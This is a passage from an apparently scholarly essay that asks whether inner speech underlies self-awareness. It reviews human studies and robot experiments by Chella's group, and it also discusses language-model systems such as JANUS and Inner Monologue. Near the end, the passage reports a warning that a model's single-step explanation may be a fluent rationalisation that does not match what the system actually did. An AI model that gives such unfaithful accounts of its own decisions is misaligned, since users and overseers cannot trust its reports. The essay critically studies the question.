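More direct evidence comes from Descriptive Experience Sampling, in which a beeper goes off at random moments during the day and people report what was in their minds just before. According to Morin, about a quarter of these moments typically contain inner speech, and people who never report any are very rare. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, a commentary on Lind and on Nedergaard and Lupyan, points out that both sides of the dispute over anendophasia appeal to this method. By Morin's estimate, people spend much of their waking lives without talking to themselves, but they may not be thinking about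 themselves at those times either. It would be more useful to count how many of the moments when people were thinking about themselves contained words.

### Preventing people from talking to themselves

Researchers can test whether inner speech aids a mental activity by blocking it for a few minutes, usually by having people repeat something aloud, as in the experiment on logical inferences that Bernués and Jorba cite. The 2026 review describes two such experiments. Lidstone and colleagues found that children did worse on a planning puzzle, the Tower of London, when they could not talk to themselves. Tullett and Inzlicht had adults press a button at one signal and hold back at another, and found that they had more trouble controlling themselves when their inner voice was blocked.

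These experiments are better evidence than any of the questionnaires, and they suggest that Morin is right to reject the word "epiphenomenon". They also help explain why the questionnaires found so little. Talking to oneself may help at a difficult moment without making habitual self-talkers any better at running their lives. But both experiments concern self-control, and a child who mutters "now the red one" to get through a puzzle need not be learning anything about herself.

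Of the findings Chella and colleagues cite, the one about mind-wandering comes closest to showing that self-awareness depends on inner speech. They cite Bastian and colleagues, among others, for the claim that inner speech helps people notice that their minds have wandered. Noticing this is a small case of self-awareness, because it means recognizing a fact about one's own thoughts. If the finding is sound, inner speech contributes to at least this kind of self-awareness and doesn't just accompany it. But the finding doesn't show that inner speech helps people form a lasting picture of their own character, which is where Morin expects it to matter most. Researchers could test that by blocking inner speech while people judge their own traits, and checking whether their judgments then agree less with their friends' judgments of them.

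Current evidence supports the view that inner speech often accompanies thought about oneself, and it is reasonable to believe that it sometimes helps. There is little evidence that it is necessary, apart from the disputed case of one stroke patient. Chella and colleagues were therefore justified in seeing inner speech as a promising thing to give a robot.

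## Whether a robot that hears its own sentences is self-aware

Chella and colleagues tested their speech loop on Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics. They gave it a simple scene, some fruit and cutlery on a table, so they could study inner speech without also solving the well-known problems of robot vision, movement and language. The robot could not handle ambiguous scenes.

### How the speech loop works

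The robot gets information about its surroundings through its camera and about itself through its internal sensors. The design allows for information about the robot's emotions, beliefs, desires and intentions as well as its body, but the worked examples involve only the body. A perception module turns what the camera and sensors detect into words and sends them to the phonological store, which acts as the robot's inner ear. A word arrives there in the same form whether it comes from the camera or from a person speaking.

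A central executive then searches the robot's memory for related information. Long-term memory contains facts, such as that a red apple is a kind of apple, and rules for building sentences and forming expectations. The central executive uses these to compose a phrase, which a module for "covert articulation" returns to the phonological store, either directly if the phrase is silent or through the perception module if it is spoken. The phrase then counts as new input, and the cycle starts again.

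Suppose the robot sees an apple. The perception module produces the words "apple", "round" and "green". The robot processes words in the order they arrive, so it starts with "apple", searches its memory and forms the phrase "apple is a fruit". When this phrase comes back, it triggers another search, which finds that oranges are fruit too. The robot forms the phrase "orange is a fruit", expects to see an orange, and looks for one on the table. It finds one, and the word "orange" enters the phonological store. Then the word "knife" comes up, and the robot finds a knife as well.

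The robot gets from the apple to the orange by a rule that the researchers wrote into the program, and they call the result a linguistic expectation. But the rule as printed would not lead the robot to the orange. Under that rule, if two things belong to the same category and one of them is present, the robot should expect the category. On seeing an apple, it would then expect fruit, which it has already found. The example works only if the robot expects the other member of the category, which is presumably what the researchers meant.

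The robot learned to associate the knife with the apple during training, when the researchers gave it lists of things that appear together, such as an apple and a knife or a pear and a fork. They stored these pairs in an attractor network, a neural network that retrieves a whole stored pattern when given part of it. "Apple" can therefore call up "knife", although no rule connects them.

In this example the robot needs the loop, because it has to hear itself say "apple is a fruit" before it thinks of oranges, but it is only learning about the table.

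### The robot watches its own arm

In the next example, a person reaches for the apple. The robot recognises that the forearm is moving, infers that the upper arm must be moving too, and concludes "arm is moving". Once the hand has closed on the apple, the robot adds "arm holds apple" and "grasp apple". In the example after that, the robot picks up the apple itself. Its ordinary control routines plan and carry out the movement while it monitors its arm with its camera and motion sensors. It produces nearly the same phrases as before, but they now include "my arm is moving" and "I grasp apple".

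Chella and colleagues call this a simple form of self-awareness because the robot's speech is about its own actions. The claim is defensible under their own definition of self-awareness, since the robot does register facts about its own arm.

It is far from clear that inner speech has anything to do with the robot's self-awareness. The robot can tell that the arm is its own from the arm's motion sensors and the camera image, and it has to do this before it can form a phrase with "my" in it. If knowing whose arm is moving amounts to self-awareness, the robot is self-aware before it says anything, and if it doesn't, adding the word "my" will not make the robot self-aware.

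A supporter of the design could reply that the speech helps with what the robot does next. In the architecture, a path from the phonological store back to the module that senses the robot's body allows self-focus, the mode in which the robot's expectations concern itself. After saying "my arm is moving", the robot might check whether its hand now holds the apple. Speech would then keep the robot's attention on itself after the sensors had turned it there, which is also the most plausible role for inner speech in people. The robot might also remember "I grasp apple" and use it later to answer who took the apple.

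Both suggestions are reasonable, but neither shows that the robot needs words. Its control routines planned the grasp, so the robot already had the information that it was grasping something. An engineer could send that information straight to memory, or make the robot check its hand whenever its arm moves, without having it produce a sentence.

Two comparisons would help settle the question. In one, the robot would form its sentences as usual but not hear them. It would presumably still know whose arm was moving, but it might never get as far as "I grasp apple". In the other, the same modules would exchange the same facts in a code without words. If the robot did equally well, the benefit would come from sharing information, not from speech. Clowes and Morse made a similar check on their simulated agents. Chella and colleagues report neither comparison nor any other quantitative test of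 their robot.

A more recent design shows that a machine's inner speech may contribute little. Nyman (2026), in *Behaviora*, cites the 2020 article and describes a simulated arm that reaches for a ball. Nyman sets a value for the arm's confidence, and a low value makes the arm hesitate. In one demonstration the program also displays prewritten inner speech, such as "I am not fully certain of the distance yet." The arm also hesitates in the other demonstrations, which have no inner speech. Nyman presents the sentences as a way for people to read the arm's internal state, and does not claim that the arm has experiences.

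A robot could learn some things about itself by speaking. If it did not know whether its loudspeaker was working, it could find out by saying "hello" and listening for its own voice. But when it hears itself say "my arm is moving", it gets back a fact that it already had.

### Setting a table with and without self-talk

Pipitone and Chella soon made their own comparison. In *What robots want?*, Pepper helped one person set a table according to rules of etiquette, in 30 trials with self-talk and 30 without. In 20 trials of each kind, the researchers created a difficulty: the person asked for something that broke the rules or for an object already on the table, or part of the robot malfunctioned.

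The robot succeeded in 26 trials with self-talk and 18 without. The participant judged its decisions to be traceable in 28 trials with self-talk and 12 without. Self-talk also slowed the robot, which took an average of 59 seconds to start carrying out a request, compared with 4 seconds without self-talk.

These results are hard to interpret, because only the self-talking robot could ask the person what to do when a request caused a problem, and a robot does not need inner speech to do that. In one trial, the person asked for a fork that was already on the table. The self-talking robot pointed this out and asked what the person really wanted. The person asked for a glass instead, and the trial counted as a success. Without self-talk, the robot explained why it could not pick up the fork, then stopped, and the trial counted as a failure.

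The scoring also favoured self-talk. In another trial, the person told the robot to put the napkin on the fork, although etiquette required it to be on the plate. The self-talking robot asked for confirmation and then put the napkin on the fork, which Pipitone and Chella scored as a success. They write that without self-talk the robot would either do nothing or put the napkin in the wrong place, and that the trial failed either way. The same placement could therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on whether the robot asked first. This may be justified, since it is sensible to check with someone before breaking a rule, but it means the score partly measures whether the robot asks questions.

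The study measured task success, speed and transparency, not self-awareness. The trials with a faulty component came closest, because the robot had to take its own condition into account. But the researchers had entered the fault into the robot's knowledge before the trial began. They would have learned more by hiding the fault and checking whether the robot found it sooner when it talked to itself. Even so, Pipitone and Chella describe their framework as "an essential step" towards a model of robot self-consciousness.

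### The robot in front of a mirror

In the mirror test, an experimenter secretly puts a mark on an animal's face and then shows it a mirror. An animal that touches the mark on its own body has recognised itself. Earlier robots usually attempted the test by matching their movements with those of the reflection. The robot in Pipitone and Chella's *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech* (2021) instead turns the signals from its sensors into symbols, talks to itself about them, and infers whether the robot in the mirror is itself.

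This experiment comes closest of all the later ones to testing self-awareness. But Morin had already argued, in *Self-recognition, theory-of-mind, and self-awareness* (2010), that passing the mirror test shows only a limited kind of self-awareness. He thought it requires only a representation of one's own body to compare with the image in the mirror, not access to one's thoughts, emotions or motives.

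Morin was arguing against the psychologist Gordon Gallup, who holds that an animal could not recognise itself in a mirror unless it already had a concept of itself, and that animals that do recognise themselves can also work out what others are thinking. Morin's best evidence comes from people who can recognise their reflection but lack some knowledge of themselves, or the reverse. In one study, 96% of people with Down syndrome recognised themselves in a mirror, but only 57% showed awareness of their disability. A patient who could not recognise faces, including their own, still had perfect knowledge of their own personality traits. Neither result should occur if recognising one's reflection and knowing one's own mind were the same ability.

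Morin's argument applies to the robot too. If it correctly infers "that is me", it knows something about its body, which it also knew when it watched its arm. Pipitone and Chella say psychologists have shown that inner speech matters for solving the mirror test. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that, according to Morin, chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins and magpies pass it. Children pass between 18 and 24 months, years before they are thought to develop inner speech. A robot may well be able to recognise itself by reasoning in sentences, but other robots, animals and toddlers recognise themselves without doing so.

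### Whether people trust a robot that talks to itself

Trust was the most practical reason for making a robot's inner speech audible. In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation*, Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2021) asked 27 volunteers to set a table on a tablet screen with Pepper's help. Pepper spoke formally to the participants and in a chattier style to itself, with a different tone of voice and a sound effect. It might say to itself, for example, that a knife is dangerous but cannot hurt a robot.

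The volunteers filled in questionnaires before and after the session. Their average trust score rose from 65.70 to 68.91, which was barely statistically significant. They also rated the robot as more human-like (3.31 on a five-point scale, up from 2.70) and slightly more intelligent, but no safer. The researchers had planned a control group that would work with a robot that did not talk to itself, but they could not recruit it in time because of the pandemic. As they acknowledge, the scores might have risen because people had spent a quarter of an hour with a robot, whether or not it talked to itself.

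Pipitone and colleagues replaced most of the architecture with a script so that every participant would have the same experience. Each event on the tablet had a number that triggered a fixed sentence. This was a sensible way to run the experiment, but it means participants were responding to lines the researchers had written. People could trust a scripted robot as much as one that really reasoned in words, so a higher trust score is not evidence of self-awareness. It also does not show that the trust is deserved. To test that, researchers would need to find out whether people rely on the robot more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

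In *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance*, Belcamino, Carfi and colleagues (2025) say the group's 2024 article on trust showed that talking to itself aloud can make a robot seem more lively and intelligent. They say these impressions underpin trust, but still call for a user study of how inner speech affects trust.

### Language models as inner speech

The 2020 robot could say only what its small store of facts and rules allowed. Large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next, have removed that limit. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposes using them as the inner speech of a larger system rather than as complete minds. He argues that language models on their own lack things people have, such as lasting memories of their own lives, stable goals and a single point of view. Other modules could supply these,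 and the language model could coordinate the modules, much as Vygotsky thought speech helps a child organise what she is doing.

One of Buckner's examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system that Google researchers described in 2022. One module describes the scene in words, another reports whether the last action succeeded, and a language model uses these reports to write the next step. When the robot failed to lift a block and the researchers hinted that it was too heavy, the next step the model wrote was to find a lighter one. Re-entry has a clear practical benefit here, and the system even took account of a limit on what it could do, although it needed the hint.

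Text that a model writes for itself can also help with reasoning. Buckner reports that GPT-4 solved 7.3% of problems in an arithmetic game on its own, but 74% when a program had it write out several possible steps and evaluate them. But the words may not always matter. In a 2024 experiment, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained language models to produce rows of dots before answering, and the models solved problems that they could not solve without the dots. The researchers attribute this to the extra computation the dots allowed. So when a robot improves by talking to itself, the improvement may not come from what it says.

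Buckner also discusses a doubt that inner speech could carry self-awareness at all. Peter Langland-Hassan argues that to inform the rest of the mind, inner speech would have to be both an inner sound and a message that carries its own interpretation, and that it cannot be both. Wade Munroe replies that inner speech could inform the rest of the mind if the right systems for attention and control regulated it. The Palermo robot of 2020 avoids the difficulty in a way that people cannot, because its designers decided in advance what every word connects to. Buckner suggests that systems built around language models could help test who is right.

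Chella's group has built two such systems, both of which give advice about diet. In the 2025 version, which runs on Pepper, the inner speech module checks whether a request contains enough information and asks for more if it does not. The system feeds earlier inner speech back into the model's input, which preserves the feedback loop. Belcamino and colleagues showed samples of this inner speech to 14 people and asked them to identify what the user had requested and what the robot was going to do. They scored 2.81 out of 3 on average. This suggests that people could understand the robot's inner speech, but the study did not measure whether they trusted the robot or whether the robot knew anything about itself.

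*Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human–Robot Interaction* (Belcamino, Kilina and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor called JANUS. JANUS again uses inner speech to decide whether it has the information it needs, and it decided correctly in all 40 test cases. Participants rated this inner speech 3.89 out of 5 for clarity, compared with 4.53 for what JANUS says to users. They also found it less helpful for understanding the system's behaviour (3.61 compared with 4.37).

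Belcamino and colleagues depart considerably from the 2020 design by separating the two kinds of speech and saying that users need not hear the inner kind. They also warn that when a model produces its decision and explanation in a single step, the explanation may be a fluent rationalisation that does not match what the system did. The same warning applies to a robot's statements about itself. "I chose the salad because you are allergic to nuts" is self-knowledge only if the allergy was the reason for the choice.

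JANUS monitors itself in a limited sense, because it can detect when it lacks the information to answer. An online form that rejects an order without a postcode does something similar, though JANUS handles much more varied requests. But its inner speech is mostly about what the user wants and which details are missing. Its designers tested inner speech as a way of controlling a conversation and did not test whether it gives the system any knowledge of itself.
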